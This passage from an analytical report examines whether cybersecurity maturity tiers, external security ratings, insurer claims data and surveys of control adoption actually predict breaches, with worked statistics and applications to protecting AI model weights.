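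Liyanage and colleagues reviewed 43 publications to find out which maturity models exist, what their limitations are and what makes them hard to adopt. They did not examine whether higher levels predict fewer breaches. They say the effectiveness of these models in different kinds of organisation is under-explored. They report that general models are often too broad to fit a particular organisation, and that small firms may lack the staff to apply them. Models for a single industry can leave out whole subjects. One written for banks, for example, might neglect the physical security that a hospital needs.

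Scoring by judgement is also prone to simple inconsistency. Gulay and Maglaras (2024), in *Alignment of Cybersecurity Incident Prioritisation with Incident Response Management Maturity Capabilities*, rated six frameworks from one to five on how well they cover seven aspects of incident response. They gave ISO/IEC 27035, an international standard, four points for risk management in their table but three in their explanation. Judging a whole company from interviews and a sample of its records is harder than rating a written framework.

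Some researchers convert maturity directly into a forecast. *MAGIC* (Battaglioni, Rafaiani and colleagues, 2022) calculates the likelihood of a successful incident from questionnaires, because historical data on incidents are often missing or incomplete. The questionnaires cover an organisation's maturity, the complexity of its systems, its employees' awareness and its attractiveness to attackers. Attractiveness is part of exposure, which tiers usually leave out. One version gives the probability of exactly one incident in a given period, on the assumption that the organisation will change its defences afterwards and need a new assessment. The paper compares the method with several established ones, but agreement between methods would not show that any of them forecasts real incidents.

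Results from different studies are also hard to combine. Le reviewed 151 works on security research but did not calculate an overall effect, because maturity levels, detection accuracy and time-to-compromise have no common unit.

In the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. Thousands of customers installed them, and the intruders went on to compromise nine federal agencies. In the White House's assessment for fiscal year 2019, 72 agencies were rated "managing risk", up from 33 two years earlier, according to PubKGroup's *Government's Annual Cyber Report Shows Improvements Across the Board*. Because the campaign attacked many rated organisations, it could help test such ratings, but the total does not show how the nine victims had scored, and the assessment used a different scale from the inspectors' five levels.

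Even a full list of ratings would be weak evidence. Suppose inspectors had rated 12 of 24 agencies as effective, and the intruders compromised three of those and six of the others. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 40% of the time. The intruders also chose which agencies to pursue, presumably for the information they held. And because the backdoor came in a genuine update, agencies that installed updates promptly, and so would have earned good patching scores, were more likely to receive it than agencies that neglected them.

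The government later paid more attention to detection. OMB's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) refer to a 2021 OMB policy that sets detailed rules for keeping logs and includes its own maturity model. Better logs would help investigators establish when such an intruder arrived but would not have kept the backdoor out.

### The case for tiers

Defenders of maturity models can reply that the models were not designed to forecast breaches. The Department of Energy values a deeply ingrained practice because the organisation is more likely to keep it up over time and under stress, and to get consistent results from it. The department accepts that talented staff can do excellent work at MIL1, but the quality depends on who does the work, and the organisation seldom learns from it.

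Levels also help an organisation decide where to spend money. C2M2 users choose a target level for each domain, compare it with their current level and decide which gaps are worth closing. The Department of Energy says that aiming for the top level in every domain is usually not the best choice. A power company might reasonably want MIL3 for incident response and accept MIL1 elsewhere. Reporting a separate level for each domain shows this choice, while averaging the levels would penalise the company for it.

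Managers also need a way to discuss security with people who are not specialists. NIST presents its framework as a common language for executives, managers and technical staff. A statement such as "we respond to supplier risks inconsistently" is easier for a board to act on than a list of software flaws. The Department of Energy adds that companies can compare themselves with others in their industry if they share anonymised results. CISA (2023) told NIST that many public and private organisations were stressing the need for maturity models, though it also encouraged discussion of what "maturity" means.

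Jones proposed a scale that would keep these benefits while measuring whether controls work. An organisation would reach the top tier for an outcome, such as protecting stored data, if the controls for it worked more than 95% of the time in more than 90% of its environment. That share would have to include all of its most important assets, so a developer that protected 99% of its data but left out its model weights would be at Tier 1. The scale would be easier to check than a description of governance, but even the top tier would allow the controls on the weights to fail almost 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year, and a patient intruder could wait for one of those days.

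Good management can make such lapses rarer. Suppose a developer limits its outbound connection so that stealing a two-terabyte model would take 18.5 days. If staff lift the limit for maintenance and data can leave at 1 gigabit per second, a thief who is already inside needs only 4.4 hours. A red team testing in a normal week would not discover this. A maturity assessor might, by asking who can approve such a change, whether anyone records it and who checks that the limit is back on. But the assessor would also need to test the limit, because a developer can follow every procedure for a control that does not work.

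## Network scans, security ratings and insurance claims as predictors of breaches

Maturity assessors need an organisation's cooperation, and few assess enough organisations to compare their ratings with later breaches. Security rating companies score hundreds of thousands of organisations from outside, without their cooperation. Insurers know which of their clients later had a breach, because clients report breaches to claim. Researchers can combine the two sets of records to test whether the ratings predict breaches, a test that maturity models lack.

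### How a rating is made

SecurityScorecard is one of the large rating companies. Its *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* describes how the company maps the internet addresses and domain names that an organisation owns or uses, observes events and settings there, and turns the observations into scores.

*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) explains how a rival company, Bitsight, maps internet addresses to organisations. A researcher finds the organisation's main website, lists its subsidiaries from financial filings, and looks up the addresses registered to each, and a second researcher checks the result. For 2015, Bitsight had mapped 1.8 billion addresses, or 42% of all IPv4 addresses, and could observe about 37,000 organisations.

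A scanner then tries to connect to each address and records which ports respond. A port is a numbered channel on which a computer accepts one kind of connection, such as email or remote control. The replies can also reveal out-of-date software and badly configured encryption. To find infected machines, researchers work out which domain names a piece of malware will contact for instructions and register those names themselves. Infected machines then connect to the researchers, who can see the machines' addresses. Bitsight grades each kind of evidence and publishes an overall daily rating from 250 to 900.

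Matching internet addresses to organizations is a common source of error. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues found that the attacked website of Mansfield, Ohio, used an address belonging to Linode, which hosts many customers' sites, so they had to treat Linode's whole network as the victim. Cloud services create the same problem for security ratings, because a scanner may attribute a customer's good or bad security to the cloud provider.

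### Comparing ratings with later incidents

Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the insurance broker Marsh, tested Bitsight's ratings on its own clients in *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*. The study covers 12,000 organisations and almost 16,000 company-years between 2018 and 2021. Marsh McLennan took each company's rating at the start of a year and counted the attacks the company reported to its insurer during that year. The incident rate was 2.35%, or about 375 incidents.

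They measured predictive power with a rank-biserial correlation. Imagine drawing one company that had an incident and one that did not, over and over:

*correlation = P(victim has the better score) − P(victim has the worse score)*

A value of −1 would mean the victim always had the worse score, and 0 would mean the victim had the worse score as often as the better one. At −0.2, ignoring ties, the victim would have the worse score in 60% of pairs.

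Bitsight's grade for patching had the strongest correlation with incidents, followed by its grade for keeping browsers and operating systems up to date. The overall rating ranked fifth because its formula gave little weight to the grades that predicted best. Bitsight planned to use the results to revise the formula. The revised rating would need to be tested on new incidents, since a formula tuned to one set of breaches usually fits that set better than later ones.

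SecurityScorecard ran a similar study with Marsh McLennan on about 12,000 companies. The best predictor was "endpoint security", which includes checks of browsers and operating systems, and patching came second. Two companies with separate scanning systems have therefore linked out-of-date software to more incidents. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies used Marsh McLennan's incident records for overlapping years.

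### Why tripled odds forecast few breaches

Companies that Bitsight rated below 500 were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident as those rated 750 or above. That figure is a relative risk, one group's probability divided by another's. Other studies report an odds ratio, which divides odds instead:

*odds = p ÷ (1 − p)*

*odds ratio = odds in one group ÷ odds in the other*

Suppose 9,000 firms have good ratings and 1,000 have poor ones. In a given year, 2% of the well-rated firms have a breach, so their odds of a breach are about 0.020. If a poor rating triples the odds to 0.061, a poorly rated firm has a 5.8% probability of a breach.

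| Rating | Firms | Breach | No breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 9,000 | 180 | 8,820 |
| Poor | 1,000 | 58 | 942 |

Predicting a breach at every poorly rated firm would be wrong 94% of the time and would miss 180 of the 238 breaches. The relative risk is 2.9, close to the odds ratio because breaches are rare. The two differ widely for common events. For example, an increase in probability from 50% to 75% triples the odds but multiplies the probability by only 1.5.

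Bitsight's real figures lead to the same conclusion. The best-rated companies' incident rate can't have been above the average of 2.35%, so the rate for the worst-rated can't have been above about 11%. At least about 89% of the worst-rated companies had no reported incident that year.

An insurer can make money from such a weak forecast because the errors average out over thousands of clients. They don't average out for a company deciding whether its own defences are good enough, because it has only one case. Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024), a reinsurance broker's analysis of Bitsight's data, covered more than 62,000 companies and over 1,000 claims (Carrier Management, 2024). Ranked on scan data alone, the worst fifth of companies were 3.17 times as likely to claim as the best fifth. Dropping the worst fifth would have cut insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay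 out in claims, by about 16%.

### Forecasts from 258 measurements

Liu and colleagues tried to forecast incidents at individual organisations. They collected 258 measurements of each network, including misconfigured servers and daily counts of its addresses on blacklists for spam, phishing and scanning. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on incidents from 2013 and 2014, and tested it on later incidents.

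The model flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have a reported incident and 10% of the others. At its best setting, it flagged 88% and 4%. If 1% of 100,000 organisations were going to have an incident, the first setting would flag 900 of the 1,000 future victims along with 9,900 other organisations, so only one in 12 warnings would be right. At the best setting, fewer than one in five warnings would be right. Reported victims made up far less than 1% of the organisations in the study, so the real proportion of correct warnings would be lower, although some of the apparent false alarms were probably breaches that nobody reported.

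Liu and colleagues also report 90% overall accuracy for the model, but they point out that a model that classified every organisation as safe would be more than 99% accurate but useless.

The length and frequency of an organisation's bad spells on the blacklists mattered about twice as much to the forecast as the number of blacklisted addresses. Misconfigured servers were the worst predictor on their own, but they added a lot to the other measurements. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organisation's people and processes change more slowly than the attacks against it, so how quickly it cleaned up problems in the past remains a good guide.

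The model would also have flagged four of five of the biggest breaches of 2014 at an alarm threshold of 0.85. It narrowly missed the fifth, at the retailer Target, which scored 0.84. Home Depot scored exactly 0.85, and the forecast for the bank JP Morgan Chase was based on the score of a hosting company the bank used. Five cases with scores this close to the threshold are weak evidence of how the model would do on the next five.

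### Separating security from size

Edwards and colleagues studied infections by botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. These infections are more common than breaches. The study's external measurements explained almost half of the variation between organisations in infections per employee. The R-squared, which would be 1 if the measurements explained all of the variation, is 0.49 in the paper's discussion and 0.458 in its table of results. The model uses the logarithm of the infection rate, so it leaves out the 67% of organisations with no detected infections.

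Most of that explanatory power came from a single measurement, the number of files that people on the organisation's network shared over BitTorrent. Its correlation with infections was 0.73, compared with 0.14 to 0.18 for encryption errors and risky open services. Edwards and colleagues calculate that organisations with file sharing had 318 times as many infections per employee, other things being equal, but in their formula this multiple applies to an organisation that shares one file per employee. Of the organisations that shared any files, 90% shared fewer than 0.02 per employee, and at 0.02 the formula gives a multiple of about 12.

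Shared files often carry malware, so file sharing may have caused some of the infections directly. Expired encryption certificates, however, don't infect machines. Edwards and colleagues make no causal claim but suspect a common cause, which they call security immaturity, because an organisation that fails to block file sharing probably also fails to find and clean infected machines.

Security indicators were much less useful as predictors in a study of web hosting companies by Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that the number of addresses and domains a host managed explained 71% of the variance in abuse, such as phishing sites on its network. Adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

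The total amount of abuse grows with size even if every host is equally careful, so security may still matter considerably. If criminals misuse 1% of domains everywhere, a host with 1,000 domains will have ten bad ones and a host with 100,000 will have 1,000. If the larger host halved its rate, it would prevent 500 cases and still have 50 times as many as the smaller one. Edwards and colleagues divided infections by the number of employees, which removes much of the effect of size and is probably one reason their measurements explain more.

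Company size also strongly predicts insurance claims. In SecurityScorecard's study, 1.6% of companies with revenue below $100 million had an incident, compared with 9.9% of those above $1 billion. That sixfold difference is larger than the one between Bitsight's best and worst ratings. Carrier Management reports that revenue was the strongest predictor in Gallagher Re's study, followed by the number of internet addresses. Adding revenue, industry, location and the policy's limit to the scan data raised the ratio between the worst and best fifths from 3.17 to 6.93. Much of what predicts a claim is therefore exposure that a company can't reduce without becoming smaller.

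Nagle, Ransbotham and Westerman (2017), in *Effects of Security Management*, controlled for size by comparing each firm with itself on different days, using 133,248 daily observations of large American firms. They found that the number of open ports on a given day predicted several signs of compromise. A firm's size, location and security staff hardly change from one day to the next, so they cannot explain the result. Faster changes still could. For example, an intruder already inside might open ports, or a firm might open them for a product launch that also attracts attackers.

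### Asking insured companies about their controls

Scanners can't see whether a company trains its staff or limits administrators' powers, so Marsh asked. Its questionnaire study gave hardening a score of 5.58, far ahead of MFA. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* defines the score, which it calls signal strength:

*signal strength = P(incident, given "no") ÷ P(incident, given "yes")*

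This is a relative risk for one question at a time. The hardening question asked only whether the company's tools enforce its chosen settings on every system and reapply them if they change. The second-ranked control, at 2.92, was software that manages who has administrator rights on desktop computers.

A control with a high ratio may still prevent few additional incidents if most companies already have it, as 96% did with hardening. Combining Marsh's overall incident rate of 9.6% with the ratios and adoption rates gives the implied incident rates for companies with and without each control.

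| Control | Signal strength | Companies that have it | Incident rate with it | Incident rate without it | Fall in incidents if all had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | 96% | 8.1% | 45% | 15% |
| Managing administrator rights | 2.92 | 35% | 4.3% | 12% | 56% |
| Seven-day target for patching high-severity flaws | 2.19 | 24% | 5.0% | 11% | 47% |

The last column rests on the very generous assumption that each control causes the whole difference. Even so, it reverses the ranking, because almost every company already has hardening and extending it to the rest would do little for the group as a whole. The 5.58 also depends on the 4% of companies that answered "no". In a sample of 500, that would be 20 companies, about nine of them with incidents, and the true incident rate for such companies could plausibly be from 23% to 68%.

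Marsh's results for patching suggest that testing each control separately can mislead. A seven-day target for fixing "high" severity flaws scored 2.19, but the same target for the more dangerous "critical" flaws scored 1.57. Fixing the less dangerous flaws quickly is unlikely to protect a company more. A more likely explanation is that only unusually well-run companies set themselves the broader target.

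Coalition, a cyber insurer, found that clients running software its vendor no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim, the strongest result in its study, according to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*. Clients with a single unresolved critical flaw were only 33% more likely to claim. The difference makes sense because unsupported software will never receive another fix, while a single open flaw may be fixed within a week. But a company that still runs unsupported software has probably neglected other parts of its security too, which could also explain some of the extra claims.

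At-Bay, another insurer, found that 0.19% of clients running their own Microsoft Exchange servers made a claim, compared with 0.07% of those using Google's cloud email. The Exchange group was 2.7 times as likely to claim, but more than 99.8% of clients in each group made no claim.

### Results from 2025

Marsh repeated its questionnaire study in 2025, when most companies had adopted the basic controls. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share with endpoint detection and response, software that watches laptops and servers for signs of attack, rose from 82% to 91% in two years, and the share with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%. Once nearly every company answers "yes", the answer can't separate safe companies from unsafe ones, so Marsh looked more closely at how companies used their controls.

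Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with endpoint detection was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If these reductions compound, the likelihood would be about 34% lower with full coverage than with none. Phishing-resistant MFA was associated with a 9% lower likelihood than other kinds of MFA. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that companies did better when they let endpoint software block attacks instead of only reporting them, and when they automated their patching.

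Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. This is odd, since a response plan takes effect only after an attacker has got in. Marsh thinks that rehearsals lead companies to improve their other defences. They may also help staff stop an intrusion before it becomes serious enough to report. But companies that rehearse may simply be better run, and the comparison does not show which explanation is right. The exact rank of incident planning deserves little weight, because Musselwhite (2025), in *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk*, reported it as the fourth most effective control, while Marsh now lists it as fifth.

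### Woods and Seymour's ranking

Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reviews much of this evidence, drawing on 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities. Each study had to cover real systems that faced real attackers, and to compare security controls with an outcome that mattered to the whole organisation. Woods and Seymour extracted 128 variables. They could not average the effects, because one study might report odds ratios for claims and another the cost of a breach, so they grouped similar controls and looked for those that consistently ranked near the top.

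Managing the attack surface ranked first and prompt patching second. The first category is very broad: it includes closing ports and hardening systems, but the evidence for it also includes the findings on revenue and on the number of addresses a host manages. Woods and Seymour separate the part of the attack surface that a firm can reduce from the part that comes with its size, and only the reducible part indicates how well the firm defends itself.

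The evidence on overall scores is also less settled than the review suggests. The review reports that Bitsight's overall score predicted claims better than patching did, but Marsh McLennan ranked patching first and the overall score fifth.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation runs a control matters more than whether it has one. Patching speed, for example, depends on administrators' daily work, not a one-time purchase. Two results from outside their review fit this conclusion. Clean-up times were important in Liu and colleagues' forecasts, and Marsh found in 2025 that wider coverage went with fewer breaches. But none of these studies assigned controls at random, so they can't rule out that good administrators both run controls well and prevent breaches in other ways.

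Most of the industry studies come from companies that sell ratings, insurance or security products, and a company is unlikely to publish a finding that its own product doesn't work. Woods and Seymour are somewhat reassured that the evidence favours routine work over products, but rating companies do sell measurements of open ports and patching. Marsh McLennan's analysis of Bitsight was better protected against this conflict of interest, because Marsh McLennan's own staff compared the ratings with the claims and Bitsight never saw the claims data.

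Researchers tend to study whatever they can measure, which Woods and Seymour call the searchlight effect. Scans cover only systems that face the internet, so researchers have tested controls inside the network far less. Many of the 22 rating factors in Gallagher Re's 2022 study were highly correlated, according to slides published by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2022). A long list of predictive factors may therefore contain only a few separate pieces of information.

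### Criminals, spies and systems that scans cannot see

A developer of advanced AI could earn an excellent security rating from a scan that doesn't cover how well its model weights are protected. If the developer keeps the weights on an isolated network, as the draft SL5 standard proposes, the scanner cannot reach that network, so a perfectly run one would look the same from outside as a badly run one. The scan would still be useful for the developer's public servers and office network, where an intruder might start.

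Marsh McLennan's insurance records cover ransomware, business interruption, data breaches and similar attacks that clients reported, so they omit espionage that nobody noticed. Public databases also contain little espionage. Liu and colleagues took roughly 700 incidents from the largest one and classed 16 as espionage and 368 as attacks on web applications. They state that their method is not aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives.

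Criminals and states also choose victims differently. Many criminals scan the internet for a weakness they can exploit and attack whoever has it. If a firm patches quickly, these criminals attack someone else instead, which explains part of the firm's lower breach rate. A state that wants one developer's model weights has no substitute target, so it will keep looking for another way in. The relative risks in these studies combine the effects of being harder to break into and being passed over, and only the first would help against such a state.

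## Surveys and causal studies of spending and control adoption

In the insurance studies, companies with better security mostly reported fewer incidents, but surveys can show the opposite. Gandal, Moore and colleagues found in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* that Israeli firms with a full set of basic controls were more likely to report a recent attack than firms without it. American hospitals with more security technology also had more breaches. These correlations alone do not show that the security measures made the organizations less safe.

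### Why better-defended firms report more breaches

One explanation is timing, because firms may install a control after a breach. Suppose 1,000 firms start the year without a certain control, and attackers breach 100 of them. Sixty of the victims then install the control, as do 90 of the other 900 firms. A survey in December would find that 40% of the firms with the control had a breach that year (60 of 150), compared with 4.7% of those without it (40 of 850). The control would appear to make breaches more likely, even though no victim had it when it was breached. Cities seem to respond to attacks in a similar way. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a study by Jensen and Paine in which municipal IT spending rose over the two years after a cyberattack.

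Firms with more to steal tend to buy more security, and firms with more security tend to notice more of their breaches. In the invented figures below, which combine both effects, well-defended firms notice 80% of their breaches and poorly defended firms notice 40%.

| Firms | Number | Breached | Report a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive targets, strong security | 4,000 | 800 (20%) | 640 (16%) |
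| Attractive targets, weak security | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 120 (12%) |
| Other firms, strong security | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 16 (1.6%) |
| Other firms, weak security | 4,000 | 160 (4%) | 64 (1.6%) |
| **All with strong security** | 5,000 | 820 (16.4%) | 656 (13.1%) |
| **All with weak security** | 5,000 | 460 (9.2%) | 184 (3.7%) |

Strong security prevents a third of breaches at the attractive targets and half at the other firms. But most of the well-defended firms are attractive targets, so overall they suffer nearly twice as many breaches as the poorly defended ones and report more than three times as many. Comparing only similar firms corrects for the difference in attractiveness but not for the difference in reporting. Among the attractive targets, the well-defended firms still report more breaches even though they suffer fewer.

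### The Israeli survey

Gandal and colleagues used a survey that Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics ran from July 2020 for the National Cyber Directorate. The bureau sent it to 2,500 private businesses with more than ten employees, excluding those in agriculture, finance, education and health. The law required firms to answer, and 81% did. On average, they reported having 15 of the 20 controls listed. The researchers classed six controls as basic: a strong password policy, regular updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that the vendor still supports, and encryption.

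The survey also asked whether the firm had needed to "handle any cyber security attacks" in the previous 12 months. A firm could answer yes because of a failed attempt, so the results cover attacks that firms noticed and dealt with, not only breaches. Of the firms analysed, 46% said yes, and only about a tenth of those reported any harm.

An ordinary regression, which adjusted for revenue, number of employees, industry and use of the internet, did not remove the puzzle. Firms with all six basic controls were still 9.5 percentage points more likely to report an attack. Gandal and colleagues therefore turned to an instrumental variable, something that leads some firms to adopt more controls but has no other connection with whether they report attacks. A lottery for free security help would be ideal. Winners and losers would be alike on average before the draw, so if the help consisted only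 of installing controls, any later difference in attacks would come from those controls. The calculation is then:

*effect of controls = difference in attack rate ÷ difference in controls*

In June 2017 Israel's Cyber Directorate issued a directive of more than 140 pages on how to defend an organisation. Firms were not assigned to follow it by lottery. The survey asked firms whether they knew of the directive and had implemented it. Of the 993 that knew of it, 384 said they had fully implemented it, and Gandal and colleagues compared these with the other 609. The attacks in the survey happened in 2019 or later, so firms that followed the directive had probably installed their controls before the attacks.

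Among firms that had implemented the directive, 42% reported an attack, compared with 49% of the others. After adjustment for other firm characteristics, the published coefficients imply a gap of about 5.8 percentage points. The likelihood of having all six basic controls was 15.4 points higher among firms that had implemented the directive. Dividing 5.8 by 15.4 gives the main result, that having all six controls lowers the chance of reporting an attack by about 38 points. For large, high-revenue firms that use cloud services and sell online, having all six lowers the estimated chance from 80% to 42%.

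The researchers repeated the analysis using the number of controls. Implementing the directive was associated with 1.24 more controls, so each additional control lowers the chance by about 4.7 percentage points. For the same kind of large firm, having 18 controls instead of 13 lowers the chance from 81% to 58%.

### How far the instrument convinces

The directive meets the first requirement of an instrument, a clear relationship with the controls. Its *F*-statistic is about 26, well above the customary minimum of 10. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5. Its *p*-value is 0.09, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The estimate is significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that controls make reported attacks more common.

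The assumption that the directive affects attacks only through the controls is harder to accept, because firms chose whether to implement the directive. Gandal and colleagues treat that choice as a sign of vigilance and argue that vigilance reduces attacks only by leading firms to adopt controls. But a vigilant firm may also configure its controls better, watch its suppliers and remove old accounts. A yes-or-no question about 20 controls would not record any of this. Gandal and colleagues also attribute the same 5.8-point gap to the six basic controls in one version of the analysis and to all 20 in the other. If the other 14 controls reduce attacks at all, the first version overstates the effect of the basic six.

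Some firms may also have answered dishonestly. A firm that tells the government it fully followed its directive may also prefer to say that nothing went wrong. Gandal and colleagues reply that only 39% of the firms claimed full implementation, which suggests that most answered frankly. Even so, a little exaggeration would be enough to produce part of a 5.8-point gap.

They acknowledge a different flaw, that some firms may have implemented the directive because of an attack. They calculate that this would make the controls look less useful than they are, so they call their estimate conservative. That is fair for that flaw, but unrecorded good management and flattering answers would bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

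The 38-point reduction also cannot apply to every firm. The model subtracts the same amount for each, so the predicted chance of reporting an attack for a firm with none of the listed risk factors would fall from 26% to −12%. The study is better evidence that the positive correlation is misleading than that six controls halve the number of attacks.

The raw figures support the timing explanation. Among firms with all six basic controls, 47% of those that had implemented the directive reported an attack, compared with 65% of those that had not. Many firms in the second group may have bought their controls after an attack. Among firms without all six, the rates were similar, at 38% and 41%.

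### Security technology in American hospitals

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed American hospitals from 2005 to 2013, in a sample that grew from about 4,000 to almost 5,900. They measured investment by counting how many security technologies each hospital had, up to ten, from firewalls to fingerprint scanners. They matched the hospitals to public records of 938 breaches, including accidental ones.

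The researchers expected hospitals with more technology to have fewer breaches but found the opposite. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach. The result barely changed when they compared one year's technology with another year's breaches, so it may not be explained by hospitals buying technology after a breach. The researchers suggest that publicity about a new security system may attract hackers. Hospitals with better monitoring may also have found more breaches to report.

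Angst and colleagues proposed that many hospitals adopt technology symbolically, like a homeowner who puts up an alarm sticker without buying an alarm. Substantive adopters build the technology into their daily work. No database records which hospitals are symbolic adopters and which are substantive, so the researchers used a growth mixture model. They assumed that the hospitals fell into hidden groups and inferred those groups from how each hospital's chance of a breach changed over time.

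In the model, the chance of a breach stayed fairly flat after 2006 for one group of hospitals, which the researchers called substantive adopters, and climbed steeply for another, which they called symbolic adopters. The estimated gap between the groups grew from 1.5 percentage points in 2006 to 38 points in 2013. In the symbolic group, each additional technology was associated with odds of a breach that grew about 6% faster every year. In the substantive group, additional technology had no significant effect on the trend.

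For-profit, faith-based, older and smaller hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group, as the researchers had predicted. Teaching hospitals were more likely to be substantive adopters, although the researchers had expected them to be in the symbolic group too.

The evidence for the labels is circular because the model sorted hospitals by their breaches. The higher breach rate in one group is therefore little evidence of how its members used their technology. That group, the symbolic adopters, must also have been about 5% of hospitals or fewer, since only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach in 2013 and the gap between groups was 38 points. The idea that use matters more than ownership is plausible and fits the insurance studies, but testing it would require visiting hospitals to see how they use their technology.

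The number of breaches is also uncertain. For 2005 to 2010, Angst and colleagues counted 515 hospitals with at least one breach, while Kwon and Johnson counted 234 from the same databases. Angst and colleagues think their count is higher mainly because they recorded a breach at a parent company against every hospital it owned. They did this because most hospitals share an index of patients with their parent. Under that rule, one breach at a chain's head office can count as a breach at dozens of hospitals in the same year.

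### Early investment and official attestation

Kwon and Johnson used their own count to study when hospitals invest in security. In Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson describes the study, which covered 2,386 hospitals over five years. Security investments that hospitals made before any breach were associated with lower failure rates than those they made in response to one. Separating early from late purchases deals directly with the timing problem, but hospitals that buy security before they have to are probably better managed in other ways. The study also compares two kinds of investment, so it does not show how either compares with investing nothing.

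Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, examined whether officially declaring good practice affects breaches. American hospitals could attest that they were making "meaningful use" of electronic health records, which included protecting patients' data. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, and compared how each group's breaches changed, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if the share of hospitals breached fell from 4% to 3% among those that attested and rose from 4% to 5% among the others, the estimated effect would be −2 percentage points. The method removes any fixed difference between the groups but assumes that, without attestation, both would have followed the same trend.

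| Kind of breach | Soon after attestation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| By outsiders | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Accidental, by insiders | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, by insiders | No link | No link |

Accidental breaches may have risen early on because staff were struggling with new systems, or because hospitals had started to look for mistakes. The last row is the most relevant to a developer worried that an employee might copy its model weights, but malicious insider breaches are probably so rare that a real effect could go undetected.

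Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 243 hospitals and found that complying with security rules seemed to improve actual security at those with immature security operations but not at those with mature ones. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) studied companies under a US law that requires executives to vouch for their internal controls, and found that effective controls were associated with only 2.88% fewer breaches.

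### The Gordon-Loeb model

Even a firm that knew its controls worked would have to decide how much to spend on them. The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model in 2002. A firm stands to lose *L* in a breach, which has probability *v* if it spends nothing more. Spending *z* lowers the probability to *S(z, v)*, and the firm chooses *z* to maximise:

*net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z*

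An organization should keep spending on security until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. In a simple model, each dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so spending *z* lowers the probability of a breach from *v* to *S* = *v* × exp(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. If a breach would cause a loss of *L*, the best amount to spend is ln(*kvL*)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss *vL*, this is ln(*x*)/*x*, with *x* = *kvL*. The share peaks at 1/*e*, or about 37%, when *x* equals *e* (about 2.718).

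For a firm with an expected loss of $1 million, the results are:

| Share of remaining risk that each $100,000 removes | Best spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 14% | $272,000 | $663,000 |
| 24% | $368,000 | $364,000 |
| 50% | $279,000 | $144,000 |

The best security budget approaches 37% of the expected loss only when spending is moderately effective. If spending achieves very little, the firm does better to accept the risk, and if it works very well, a modest amount removes most of the risk.

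Gordon and Loeb showed that this ceiling holds for two families of functions. *SECAdvisor* (2023) cites a later proof that covers "log-convex" functions, where each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the one before, or a smaller one. Some defences don't fit this pattern. If a project costs $900,000 and removes a $1 million expected loss only once it is complete, the firm should spend the whole $900,000. A developer that must close every route to its model weights may face such a choice, because closing nine routes out of ten may hardly slow a determined thief.

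The model also treats attackers as a fixed hazard. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains, and finds that a defender may rationally spend up to the entire potential loss. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the original model to attacks that come in bursts. All of these versions require an estimate of *S*, the effect of spending on breaches, which the surveys and hospital studies tried to measure. Without that estimate, the 37% figure gives a firm a ceiling for its budget but no evidence that the spending will reduce breaches.

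### Budgets and what followed

Researchers seldom see firms' security budgets. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) notes that few studies analyse how much firms invest, and cites a 2016 estimate that a typical firm spends about $200,000 a year. Many researchers use substitutes for spending data. Angst and colleagues counted technologies, and according to Gandal and colleagues, another team counted security-related words in the official filings of 311 American companies.

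The findings on spending mostly concern losses or investors' opinions. *The Drivers of Cyber Risk* reports that financial firms face more cyberattacks than other firms but lose less on average, and attributes this to their proportionately greater spending on IT security. Banks also have strict regulators and long experience of fraud, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of spending. In Jensen and Paine's study of cities, the interest that investors demanded on municipal bonds did not change within 30 days of an attack, then gradually fell over the next two years as IT spending rose. Jensen and Paine argue that the spending reduced cyber risk. The bond prices show at most that investors believed this, and investors could not see how many attacks the cities had stopped.

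None of this gives a breach rate for each level of spending. A budget would be a crude predictor of breaches anyway, because $1 million spent cleaning up after an intrusion looks the same in the accounts as $1 million spent preventing one.

### Self-reported breaches

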